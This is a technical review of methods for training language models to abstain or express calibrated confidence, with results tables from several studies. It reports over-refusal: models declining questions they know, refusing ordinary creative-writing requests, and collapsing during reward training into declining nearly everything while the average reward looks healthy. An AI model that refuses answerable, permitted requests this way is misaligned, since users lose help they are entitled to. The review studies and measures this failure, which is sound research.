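Gekhman and colleagues studied answers in general, so their result doesn't show how much harm remains when "I am unsure" follows each new fact. Since models learn new facts slowly, a short training run should limit the harm, and R-Tuning makes only one pass through its data. Calculating the training loss only on the words "sure" and "unsure" would be a more direct solution, because the model would see the answer without learning to produce it.

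### Putting the doubt first, or into the mix

A confidence statement before the answer preserves the difference between seven and ten correct samples out of ten, which a yes-or-no label loses. The developer can use one of the model's own correct samples as the answer, which avoids most of the risk of teaching new facts. This method requires ten samples per question and makes replies longer. The confidence statement also comes before the answer, so it can't be based on what the model has written.

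Training on one copy per sample conveys the same information without any words of doubt. Suppose the model gives probability q to answering "Ouagadougou" and 1 − q to apologising. Ignoring differences in wording, its average loss over the ten copies is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.7. The model's probability of answering therefore comes to match its chance of being right. The user doesn't see this probability, though. At a temperature of 0, a model that had learned the mix perfectly would answer when its chance of being right was above one half and apologise otherwise.

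### The *Alignment for Honesty* experiment

Yang and colleagues compared most of these forms on the same 8,000 TriviaQA questions. They mainly trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, updating all of its weights instead of using an adapter. ABSOLUTE pairs each known question with one of the model's own correct answers and each unknown question with the fixed apology. CONFIDENCE-NUM adds a percentage before each known answer, and CONFIDENCE-VERB adds one of five phrases, from "I'm really not sure about this" to "I'm absolutely certain". MULTISAMPLE includes one copy of the question for each answer sampled from the model.

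The first three methods count a question as known if at least one of ten samples is right. For comparison, an ordinary fine-tuned model learned the dataset's answers to the unknown questions, and a prompt-only version received an instruction that allowed it to decline. The abstention-trained models received that instruction too, both in training and in testing. The table gives results on 9,960 other TriviaQA questions, with all scores out of 100:

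| Version | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 71.5 |
| Prompt only | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| ABSOLUTE | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| CONFIDENCE-NUM | 61.1 | 12.4 | 74.4 | 69.8 |
| CONFIDENCE-VERB | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| MULTISAMPLE | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

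The comparison between ABSOLUTE and the two CONFIDENCE versions is the most informative, because all three use the same rule to separate known from unknown questions. They differ only in how the known answers begin and in a few extra words in the apology. Yet adding degrees of confidence to the known answers made the model decline more of the questions it would have got wrong. Yang and colleagues suggest that the finer scale helps the model locate the limits of its knowledge.

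MULTISAMPLE's lead is harder to interpret. Its training mix favours answering only when more than half the samples are right, while ABSOLUTE's rule favours answering when even one is right. Some of the difference therefore probably comes from MULTISAMPLE's stricter threshold, and ABSOLUTE with a threshold of 0.5 would be a fairer comparison. MULTISAMPLE also trains on far more text, with one pass through 80,000 examples against ABSOLUTE's two passes through 8,000.

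The honesty score also makes MULTISAMPLE look better than it is. The original model got about 7,340 test questions right and 2,620 wrong, but the score gives the two groups equal weight. One point of over-conservativeness therefore means declining about 73 questions the original model got right, while one point of prudence means declining at most 26 it got wrong. MULTISAMPLE scores 1.8 points higher on honesty than CONFIDENCE-VERB, but it declines about 380 more questions that the original model got right.

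CONFIDENCE-VERB's accuracy is surprisingly high. It declined about 780 questions the original model had answered correctly, but gave only about 40 fewer correct answers in total. Some of the difference must come from wrong answers that became right, or from replies that contained both an apology and the correct answer, which count as declined in one score and correct in the other. Yang and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that writing the confidence phrase gives the model extra computation before it answers or reduces the harm of training on weakly known facts.

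### Transfer and helpfulness

Yang and colleagues also tested the models on three other question sets. Non-AmbigQA contains 5,325 clearly worded questions from a collection of real Google queries. PUQA asks who wrote each of 1,000 scientific papers published in 2023, which the model should not know. PKQA contains the 1,000 easy questions that the original model wrote and answered correctly.

| Version | Non-AmbigQA, honesty | Non-AmbigQA, accuracy | PUQA, declined | PKQA, declined |
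|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 57.4 | 46.9 | 28.9% | 1.5% |
| ABSOLUTE | 60.6 | 47.5 | 34.2% | 8.0% |
| CONFIDENCE-NUM | 67.5 | 47.0 | 87.3% | 5.1% |
| CONFIDENCE-VERB | 68.7 | 49.5 | 79.9% | 3.6% |
| MULTISAMPLE | 70.2 | 44.3 | 86.2% | 9.4% |

The advantage of graded confidence carries over to other datasets and is very large on PUQA. But every PUQA question has the form "Who wrote the paper...?", so a model could score well by declining every question of that form. Adding questions about famous papers would show whether the model can distinguish papers whose authors it knows from those whose authors it doesn't. The Non-AmbigQA results are better evidence of transfer because the questions are more varied and the model knows the answers to many of them.

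The behaviour hardly transferred to multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, CONFIDENCE-VERB declined only 2.6 per cent of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Adding 284 MMLU examples raised this to 14.6 per cent.

CONFIDENCE-VERB also worked on other models, though its effect on accuracy varied:

| Model | Honesty, prompt only | Honesty, CONFIDENCE-VERB | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
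| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 62.7 | 72.3 | 69.1 → 68.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 60.6 | 74.1 | 73.7 → 73.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 56.7 | 71.3 | 84.6 → 83.1 |
| InternLM-Chat-7B | 55.6 | 70.8 | 41.9 → 38.2 |
| Qwen-Chat-7B | 50.0 | 68.5 | 44.4 → 49.6 |
| Baichuan2-Chat-7B | 55.2 | 74.4 | 58.9 → 51.2 |

Yang and colleagues see signs that larger models learn more from the abstaining examples, but this pattern doesn't hold for the trained Llama models. The 70B model has the lowest honesty score of the three, although it declines the smallest share of questions it could have answered.

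The researchers checked whether training made the 13B model less useful for other tasks by giving it 1,320 requests for summaries, code, creative writing and other help. On average, GPT-4 rated the original model's replies 8.62 out of 10, CONFIDENCE-VERB's 8.61 and MULTISAMPLE's 8.56. A second judge found equally small differences. For code, however, GPT-4's rating fell from 6.11 to about 5.7 for both trained models. The test left out the instruction that allowed the model to decline, so it doesn't show how helpful the model would be in a system that always includes that instruction.

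### Does the stated confidence mean anything?

*Alignment for Honesty* scores an answer the same way whether it follows "I'm about 20% confident" or "I'm absolutely certain." Yang and colleagues did not study calibration, so their results don't show whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to give both an answer and a confidence level for elementary maths problems. GPT-3 finds different problems hard than people do, so it couldn't succeed by copying how people express doubt. Its stated confidence was reasonably well calibrated, even on types of problem that weren't in its training. They also found that GPT-3 wasn't simply reporting the probabilities it gave to the words of its answers, and that simple cues such as the size of the numbers couldn't explain its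 performance.

You can partly tell how hard an arithmetic problem is by reading it, unlike a question about someone's birthday. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to state calibrated confidence, but it is weaker evidence that a model can do so for individual facts. More recent work has trained models directly on factual questions. For example, *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* uses graded scores of how well a model knows each answer.

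*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) extends the idea to answers of a paragraph or more, where a single percentage at the start would help little. The model states its confidence in individual claims as it writes. Its answer succeeds if people who read it can then make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Training uses simulated readers because collecting human forecasts is expensive, but the evaluation uses human readers.

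The resulting model improved readers' calibration, and its accuracy roughly matched or exceeded that of strong models trained for factual accuracy with reinforcement learning. Without further training, the improvement carried over to scientific questions and, in a simulated evaluation, to biographies.

### Longer answers that are only partly known

A developer can also delete the doubtful claims from a long training answer and keep the rest. In their August 2026 study, Becker and colleagues compared several ways to do this with the same Open Assistant requests and Qwen3-4B-Base:

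- FLAME, by Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), replaces the reference reply with one the base model writes itself, whenever the request calls for factual knowledge.
- UNIT-cut, by Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), keeps the reference reply but removes claims to which the base model gives a low probability.
- Evidence Rewrite checks the base model's own reply against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported claims.
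- Recall Rewrite keeps the claims in the reference reply that the base model can recall when questioned.

Recall Rewrite tests each claim that depends on knowledge with five questions, each answered twice. It keeps the claim only if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. Support must come from two questions because a single question might give the answer away. The rule allows some contradictions because vague questions can have several valid answers.

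One reference reply stated that dark matter makes up about 85 per cent of the matter in the universe. In all ten answers, the base model gave 27 per cent, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. Recall Rewrite removed the correct figure from the reply because the model didn't know it, and left the rest alone. In another case, it removed a claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. The base model gave the right year in nine of ten answers, but for three of the five questions, at least one answer named the wrong city.

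The table shows how the trained models did when asked for 500 biographies and when asked about 500 varied subjects from the WildHalu test. An automatic checker judged each claim. The counts of unsupported claims were calculated from the published percentages.

| Training replies | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported share, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 76.6% |
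| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,830 | 73.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,140 | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 84.2% |

FLAME didn't help, probably because a base model's own replies also contain hallucinations. UNIT-cut removed nearly 2,900 unsupported claims and only 18 supported ones. Recall Rewrite removed about 4,100 more unsupported claims than UNIT-cut, but also about 2,500 more supported ones. Those extra removals are worthwhile if the harm of a false claim is more than about 0.6 times the benefit of a true one.

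Most of the extra refusals were well chosen. The model trained on the original replies had attempted 248 of the 252 biographies that the Recall Rewrite model declined, and in 224 of those, fewer than 40 per cent of its claims were true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. Results on WildHalu were more mixed. The Recall Rewrite model declined 55 subjects there, and for eight of them at least 70 per cent of the other model's claims were true, including all 21 of its claims about the medicine Lovenox.

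### Why unknown claims undo the lesson

These comparisons change several things at once, so Becker and colleagues ran another test that varied mainly the share of known claims. Each training set had the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary replies and 302 refusals.

| Known share of knowledge claims in training | Biographies declined | Supported share, biographies | Supported share, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|
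| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first learned to decline biographies often. Examples of abstention seem to have little effect if the other training replies still contain facts the model doesn't know. Replies in the lower rows also had fewer claims on average, so the training data differed in more than the share of known claims. Going from half known claims to none changed little, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a linear trend, but the two experiments used very different tasks.

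On UnknownBench, Recall Rewrite made the model decline more questions of every kind. The table gives the share of each group declined, worked out from the published precision and recall:

| Part of UnknownBench | Unanswerable: original → Recall Rewrite | Answerable: original → Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA (false premises) | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| NEC (invented things) | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
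| RefuNQ (altered real queries) | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

The F1 score rose from 67.4 to 68.7 on FalseQA, from 56.4 to 68.8 on NEC and from 58.0 to 69.9 on RefuNQ. On FalseQA, however, the model's overall accuracy at separating the two groups fell slightly, from 72.6 to 70.8 per cent. The model declined a high proportion of answerable RefuNQ questions, which may be partly justified because a small model won't know many of the answers.

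Some of the unwanted refusals came from mistakes in the training replies. GPT-5-mini turned 302 replies into refusals, including seven that contained no unknown claims. One of the seven answered a question about whether someone who had eaten no food today could have eaten pizza, and others answered requests for jokes or drawings. The trained model then declined 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, a test of following instructions. Most of the 30 were creative-writing tasks. These refusals account for all of the model's 3.2-point drop on the test. Becker and colleagues suggest never allowing a refusal when the method has removed no claims, which would be an easy fix.

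Preparing a few thousand examples cost about 44 dollars in GPT-5-mini fees, or a little over a cent each. At that rate, a million would cost nearly 13,000 dollars.

Recall Rewrite also worked on OLMo 3 7B, where the share of claims in biographies that were supported rose from 37.3 to 47.3 per cent. The official OLMo 3 Instruct model, which went through preference training and reinforcement learning, did better on biographies. It made 4,860 supported claims, compared with 3,730 for Recall Rewrite, and 51.8 per cent of its claims were supported. On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite had the higher share of supported claims, at 82.7 per cent compared with 78.5. Becker and colleagues didn't test whether combining their training data with those later stages would improve on either alone.

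## Training on preference pairs and on rewards

Preference pairs and rewards can penalise a model for declining a question it knows, which imitation data can't do.

### Building pairs from a model's own answers

In public preference sets a judge picks the better reply, and the judge may not know the fact either. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by building pairs from the model's own answers and the labels in their Idk dataset. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on half of the data, so that it could produce both answers and abstentions. Then they sampled several replies to each question in the other half and paired them like this:

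| Label | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The model's correct answer | The fixed "I don't know" sentence |
| Unknown | The fixed "I don't know" sentence | The model's wrong answer |

At their threshold of 1.0, the Burkina Faso question counts as unknown, so its pair would have the "I don't know" sentence as the preferred response and "Bamako" as the rejected one. No pair has "Ouagadougou" as the preferred response and "Bamako" as the rejected one, so the model learns from the data when to answer but not which answer to give.

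DPO compares the model in training, π_θ, with a frozen copy, π_ref, which here is the model after the first round of fine-tuning. For a question x with preferred reply y⁺ and rejected reply y⁻, the loss is

L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and Cheng and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the start the two models are identical and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one.

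Only the gap between the two replies matters. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred reply by 5 and that of the rejected reply by 25. The loss drops to 0.13, although the preferred reply is now about 150 times less probable than before. This is a likely reason for a fault that Cheng and colleagues noticed: after training with DPO alone, the model sometimes couldn't write the "I don't know" sentence accurately. They therefore added the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred reply,

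L = L_DPO + α L_SFT, with L_SFT = −(1/N) Σₜ log π_θ(y⁺ₜ | x, y⁺₁, …, y⁺ₜ₋₁),

which averages over the N tokens of that reply and rises whenever it becomes less probable. The table shows how the weight α changed the truthful rate, the share of questions that the model either answered correctly or declined when they were unknown:

| Known threshold | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
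| 0.5 | 74.28% | 72.39% | 72.06% | 72.31% | 72.08% |
| 1.0 | 66.14% | 77.89% | 76.68% | 75.55% | 75.72% |

At a threshold of 1.0, a tiny amount of the extra loss added almost 12 points. At 0.5, where the model was already writing the fixed abstention sentence correctly, it subtracted about two points. Part of the 12-point gain may come from the scoring. The researchers detected abstentions by searching for the fixed sentence, so a garbled "I don't know" would have counted as a wrong answer even if the model was right to decline.

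### The Idk experiment

Cheng and colleagues compared SFT and DPO with four other approaches. The simplest was a prompt telling the untrained model to reply only "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The others work as follows:

- Best-of-ten sampling uses a reward model trained on the preference pairs. The fine-tuned model writes ten replies to each question, and the system shows the one with the highest score.
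- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method. It uses the same reward model to score replies that the model writes during training.
- Hindsight relabelling goes back to SFT. It merges the datasets for all ten thresholds, adds one in which every reply is an abstention, and puts a confidence level from 0 to 1 in front of each question. Users can later make the model more or less cautious by changing that number.

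The TriviaQA columns below cover 11,313 test questions, of which 45.05 per cent were classed as known for Llama-2-7b-chat. Training did not use Natural Questions or ALCUNA, a set of questions about invented entities. "Declined" counts only abstentions on unknown questions.

| Method | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: declined | TriviaQA: truthful | Natural Questions: right | Natural Questions: declined | Natural Questions: truthful | ALCUNA: declined |
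|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.36% | 29.58% | 66.93% | 19.75% | 41.72% | 61.47% | 91.67% |
| SFT | 28.57% | 46.19% | 74.75% | 15.93% | 53.99% | 69.92% | 98.01% |
| DPO | 39.30% | 38.59% | 77.89% | 20.91% | 45.60% | 66.51% | 98.08% |
| PPO | 35.90% | 40.57% | 76.47% | 23.13% | 42.08% | 65.21% | 92.66% |
| Best-of-ten | 38.37% | 40.59% | 78.96% | 20.55% | 47.40% | 67.95% | 98.32% |
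| Hindsight relabelling | 27.36% | 48.55% | 75.91% | 15.40% | 56.90% | 72.30% | 98.96% |

SFT made the model far too cautious on TriviaQA, where it declined 43 per cent of the questions whose answers it knew. DPO largely corrected this, producing about 1,210 more right answers than SFT but about 860 fewer justified abstentions. Best-of-ten sampling did slightly better than DPO, but it requires the model to write ten replies to every question.

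On Natural Questions the order changes, and both SFT and hindsight relabelling beat DPO. Cheng and colleagues explain that preference training leads the model to answer more often, which helps less on a harder set. The truthful rate also favours declining on this set. Only 24.65 per cent of the questions counted as known to Llama-2-7b-chat, so a model that declined everything would score 75.35 per cent, higher than any method in the table. The result shows that the training carried over to new questions, but it doesn't show which method best trains a model to decline the right ones.

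Cheng and colleagues ran only SFT on larger models. The truthful rate was 75.35 per cent with 13 billion parameters and 80.55 per cent with 70 billion, which they take as evidence that larger models are better at telling what they know. But much of the 70B model's lead over the 7B model probably comes from knowing more answers. It answered about 66 per cent of the questions, compared with 35 per cent for the 7B model. Its answers were right more often (87 per cent against 83), while its abstentions were justified slightly less often (68 per cent against 71). They did not test whether DPO would reduce over-abstention at that size.

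### Scoring fresh answers

Preference pairs rely on stored labels, which describe the model as it was when tested. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead scores new answers throughout training. This still requires an answer key, but nobody has to sort the questions into known and unknown beforehand, and a question can become known as the model improves.

A right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. TruthRL feeds these rewards into group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that samples several replies to the same question and compares them with each other. Each reply gets an advantage,

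Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and replies with a negative advantage less probable. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalizes moving away from the starting model.

Here are the advantages for three invented groups of eight replies:

| Replies in the group | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
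|---|---|---|---|
| 5 right, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | +0.73 | −0.44 | −1.60 |
| 2 right, 3 wrong, 3 abstentions | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 |
| 0 right, 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | — | +1.73 | −0.58 |

In the first group the rewards sum to 3, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.857. An abstention therefore gets (0 − 0.375)/0.857 = −0.44. Training discourages the model from declining this question, which it usually answers correctly, and strongly encourages it to decline the one it always gets wrong. The score for abstaining becomes positive when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the threshold of one half that Chow's rule gives for a penalty of 1. Wei and colleagues say that abstention is penalised in any group that contains a right answer, but the middle row is a counterexample.

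A binary reward, which gives −1 to errors and abstentions alike, works much worse. All eight replies in the last group would score −1 and have an advantage of 0, so the model would learn nothing from the question. In the other two groups, training would discourage abstentions as much as errors. When Wei and colleagues tried this reward, the model soon stopped abstaining.

### What TruthRL achieved

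Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. Some runs supplied retrieved documents with each question and others didn't. The table gives Llama's averages over the four sets, with the declined share worked out from the other two:

| Method | No documents: right | No documents: wrong | No documents: declined | With documents: right | With documents: wrong | With documents: declined |
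|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Ordinary SFT | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When given no documents, R-Tuning and TruthRL declined about the same share of questions, so their results are fairly comparable. TruthRL gave many more right answers and many fewer wrong ones. However, this version of R-Tuning labelled a question as known if at least one of 256 sampled answers was right, and this very loose rule probably made R-Tuning a weaker baseline.

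The behaviour also persisted outside factual questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, R-Tuning declined to answer 91.3 per cent of questions. TruthRL declined 2.7 per cent and answered 84.6 per cent correctly, slightly more than the untrained model.

Wei and colleagues tested whether stored labels would help. For questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training, they gave +1 for an abstention and −1 for anything else. This lowered the average score (right answers minus wrong ones) from 25.6 to 23.2 when the model was given documents. They think the labels went out of date as the model learned.

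They also varied the reward for abstaining, using CRAG with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

They conclude that a neutral reward gives the best balance. But the score in the last column gives abstentions 0, so we would expect the reward that matches it to score best. Someone who thinks errors are worse than this score implies might prefer +0.5. Adjusting the abstention reward is also not a dependable way to set coverage. It changed the declined share by 18 points here, but Zhang and colleagues report that TruthRL's coverage barely changed when they retrained it with other abstention rewards.

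### How training can drift towards declining everything

A reward that penalises errors can also teach a model to decline questions it can answer well. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) describes mathematically how this happens.

They treat abstention as a gate. The model computes a number v and answers with probability p = σ(v). As before, answering earns m = q − λ(1 − q) on average, where q is the chance that the answer is right. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, a KL divergence with strength β, adds a pull back towards the original value v₀. Training then changes v in proportion to

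p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The term m comes from the reward, and the rest of the bracket comes from the KL penalty. The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both and approaches zero as the model stops answering. The KL penalty should bring the model back to answering, but its effect therefore weakens along with the effect of the reward that led the model to abstain.

One of their simulations uses a penalty of 4.5 and an even mix of two kinds of question, which the model gets right 90 and 20 per cent of the time. Answering the easy ones earns 0.45 points on average and answering the hard ones loses 3.4, so answering everything loses about 1.48 per question. Now suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that one value of v controls both kinds, that the model starts by answering 88 per cent of questions, and that β is 0.01:

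| Answer rate p | p(1 − p) | Push from the reward | Pull towards the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.106 | −0.156 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.369 | +0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | −0.0146 | +0.00065 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −0.00015 | +0.00001 |

The pressure to abstain always exceeds the pressure to answer, so the model keeps moving towards abstention, though ever more slowly. As it does, its average reward rises from about −1.3 towards 0. A developer watching only the average reward would think that training was going well, even though the model has stopped answering the questions it would get right nine times in ten.

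The argument needs three conditions. First, answering every question must lose points overall, which happens when the model's average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ). Second, the model must base its decisions on a shared, limited signal, so that losses on hard questions also make it less willing to answer easy ones. If every question had its own v, the model could settle near the right decision for each. Third, the model must be able to choose to abstain during training. In the class of models analysed, removing any one condition prevents the collapse.

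Their formula for the speed of the collapse also assumes a weak KL penalty, along with other conditions that a developer can check in the training logs. Their proof extends from a simple gate to written replies only if answers and refusals use separate parameters. It therefore does not cover an ordinary language model, which uses the same weights for both.

The effect of the KL penalty also depends on the order of the two probability distributions it compares. Reversing the usual order would keep the answer rate above a floor proportional to β, because the penalty would be infinite for a model that never answered.

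GRPO creates a further problem once answers become rare, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. If a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Every penalty then acts like a penalty of 1. A penalty of 4.5 is meant to make the model answer only when it is at least 82 per cent likely to be right, but GRPO would push it to answer above 50 per cent. Discarding groups in which every reply gets the same reward, a common refinement, doesn't solve this.

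### Testing the collapse on language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using short factual questions. They updated every weight and made the model begin each reply with a token for either answering or declining. This let them directly measure the probability that the model would answer. They did not use GRPO in these runs, so its rescaling cannot be the cause.

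The main test used 500 held-out questions that the 1.5B model usually got right. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time.

They then repeated the training without the reward signal from the harder questions, changing nothing else. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, which is good evidence that losses on hard questions caused the collapse on easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the gradients from both the reward and the KL penalty were practically zero, as the theory predicts.

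The 7B model, trained only once, also collapsed within ten steps and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps. It then began to answer again, and its median probability returned to 1.0 by around step 7,900. The collapse need not be permanent, but few developers would keep training for thousands of steps hoping for a recovery.

The researchers designed these tests to produce the effect by choosing a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points. All the models came from one family, and the researchers didn't test models that can decline in their own words at any point in a reply.

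In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar drift in models that reason in full sentences. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for expressing uncertainty and 0 for an error. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so these rewards produce the same advantages as TruthRL's +1, 0 and −1. During maths training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ended up expressing uncertainty on every question, while Qwen3-8B, trained in the same way, almost never did. Before training, Llama averaged 19 per cent on the maths tests and Qwen 75 per cent. Answering every question would therefore score lower than always expressing uncertainty for Llama but higher for Qwen, as the first condition requires.

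TruthRL's own results are harder to explain this way. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided the first condition because its training questions were easy enough, perhaps with the help of retrieved documents. But without documents, Llama trained with the binary reward answered every CRAG question and got only 42.8 per cent right, below the one-half threshold. TruthRL still answered 55 per cent of those questions. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, a real model doesn't necessarily collapse just because answering everything loses points.

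### Rewards that adapt

One kind of repair changes how much credit an abstention gets as the model's answers change. UCPO calculates the advantages of right and wrong answers without including the abstentions in the group. An abstention then gets a fraction γ of a right answer's advantage:

γ = [P_w/(P_u + P_w)] × (1 − P_u) − w × [P_r/(P_r + P_w)] × P_u,

where P_r, P_w and P_u are the shares of right, wrong and uncertain replies in the group and w is normally 1. The first term rewards abstention when errors are common, and the second reduces the reward as abstentions pile up on questions the model can answer. UCPO drops any group that lacks either a right or a wrong answer.

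Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep TruthRL's rewards but add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers that are right. Applied to the three groups above, the methods give an abstention these advantages:

| Replies in the group | TruthRL | TIAR | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 right, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | −0.44 | −0.87 | +0.31 |
| 2 right, 3 wrong, 3 abstentions | +0.16 | +0.36 | +0.20 |
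| 0 right, 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | +1.73 | +2.73 | Group dropped |

(The UCPO column uses the basic formula, without an adjustment that Zeng and colleagues make for small groups.)

TIAR mostly strengthens what TruthRL already does. TruthRL's expected reward for answering already depends on a question's difficulty, although Pan and colleagues argue that a fixed reward treats all questions as equally difficult. That expected reward changes sign at p̂ = 0.5, and so does TIAR's adjustment. UCPO, by contrast, encourages some abstention on a question that the model gets right in five of seven attempts, and the model learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong.

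The table below compares UCPO with the fixed reward of 0.5. Each cell gives accuracy on answered questions, then an F1 score that also penalizes declining too often. The general tasks are multiple-choice.

| Model and tasks | Before training | Fixed reward | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 75.5 / 75.5 | 76.7 / 74.8 | 79.6 / 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 19.1 / 19.1 | 24.9 / 9.0 | 28.5 / 22.7 |
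| Qwen3-8B, general | 71.9 / 71.9 | 77.0 / 72.6 | 79.7 / 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general | 43.9 / 43.9 | 56.6 / 45.3 | 58.6 / 43.1 |

UCPO prevented the collapse on maths questions for Llama, which expressed uncertainty 39 per cent of the time. That figure rose to 80 per cent when Zeng and colleagues removed the adaptive part. On the general tasks, however, UCPO's F1 score fell below that of the untrained model. Zeng and colleagues note that a multiple-choice test rewards lucky guesses, which UCPO turns into abstentions. That is a reasonable defence, but Zhang and colleagues found that, at matched coverage, UCPO was 9.4 points riskier than a filter-based method, while TruthRL was 1.5 points riskier.

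The evidence for TIAR is weaker. Pan and colleagues report a higher F1 score than TruthRL's on 17 of the 31 subsets of *AbstentionBench*, little better than chance. They also claim the best score in five of six categories, but on the six sets they present as representative, their Llama model scores highest outright on only one, by 0.2 points. Each result comes from a single training run of 20 steps on 656 questions.

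Random variation may well be larger than these differences. When Pan and colleagues multiplied their adjustment by 0.3, accuracy on one dataset fell from 54 to 37 per cent, but when they multiplied it by 0.5, accuracy was 56 per cent. They conclude that a small adjustment destabilises training, but a single unlucky run could also explain the drop. Repeating each run with several random seeds would help to show which explanation is right.

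### Scoring a stated confidence instead

UCPO and TIAR still let the model abstain during training, so they leave Che and colleagues' third condition in place. Che and colleagues propose removing it. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the developer withholds low-confidence answers only after training. The reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared difference is the Brier score. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best average result only by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is q, raising c changes the expected reward at a rate of 2(q − c), which is positive when the report is too low and negative when it is too high. With q = 0.7, a report of 0.7 earns 0.79 on average from the last two terms, while a report of 1 earns 0.70.

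Using the Brier score alone as the reward would favour wrong answers given with zero confidence. Suppose a model is right 30 per cent of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3. It earns 0.79 on average, but it could earn 1.00 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting 0. Che and colleagues prove that any weight α above 1 on correctness removes this incentive. They use 2, which raises the average reward for the original answer to 1.39 and leaves the reward for the wrong one at 1.00.

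The closest earlier method is RLCR, from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which also combines a reward for correctness with a Brier score on the model's reported confidence. Che and colleagues add an explanation of why such training should avoid the collapse. The reported confidence has no factor like p(1 − p) that cancels both forces, so a model that reports too little confidence still gets a signal to raise it. The model loses this signal if the developer stops scoring differences below the answering threshold.

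In the simulation with a penalty of 4.5 and a strong internal signal, the best possible policy answers 46.9 per cent of questions. Training on confidence reports produced a model that answered 44.2 per cent and earned 97 per cent of the best possible score. Training with abstention as a choice produced a model that answered none. With confidence reports, as with any confidence score, the developer can also change the threshold later.

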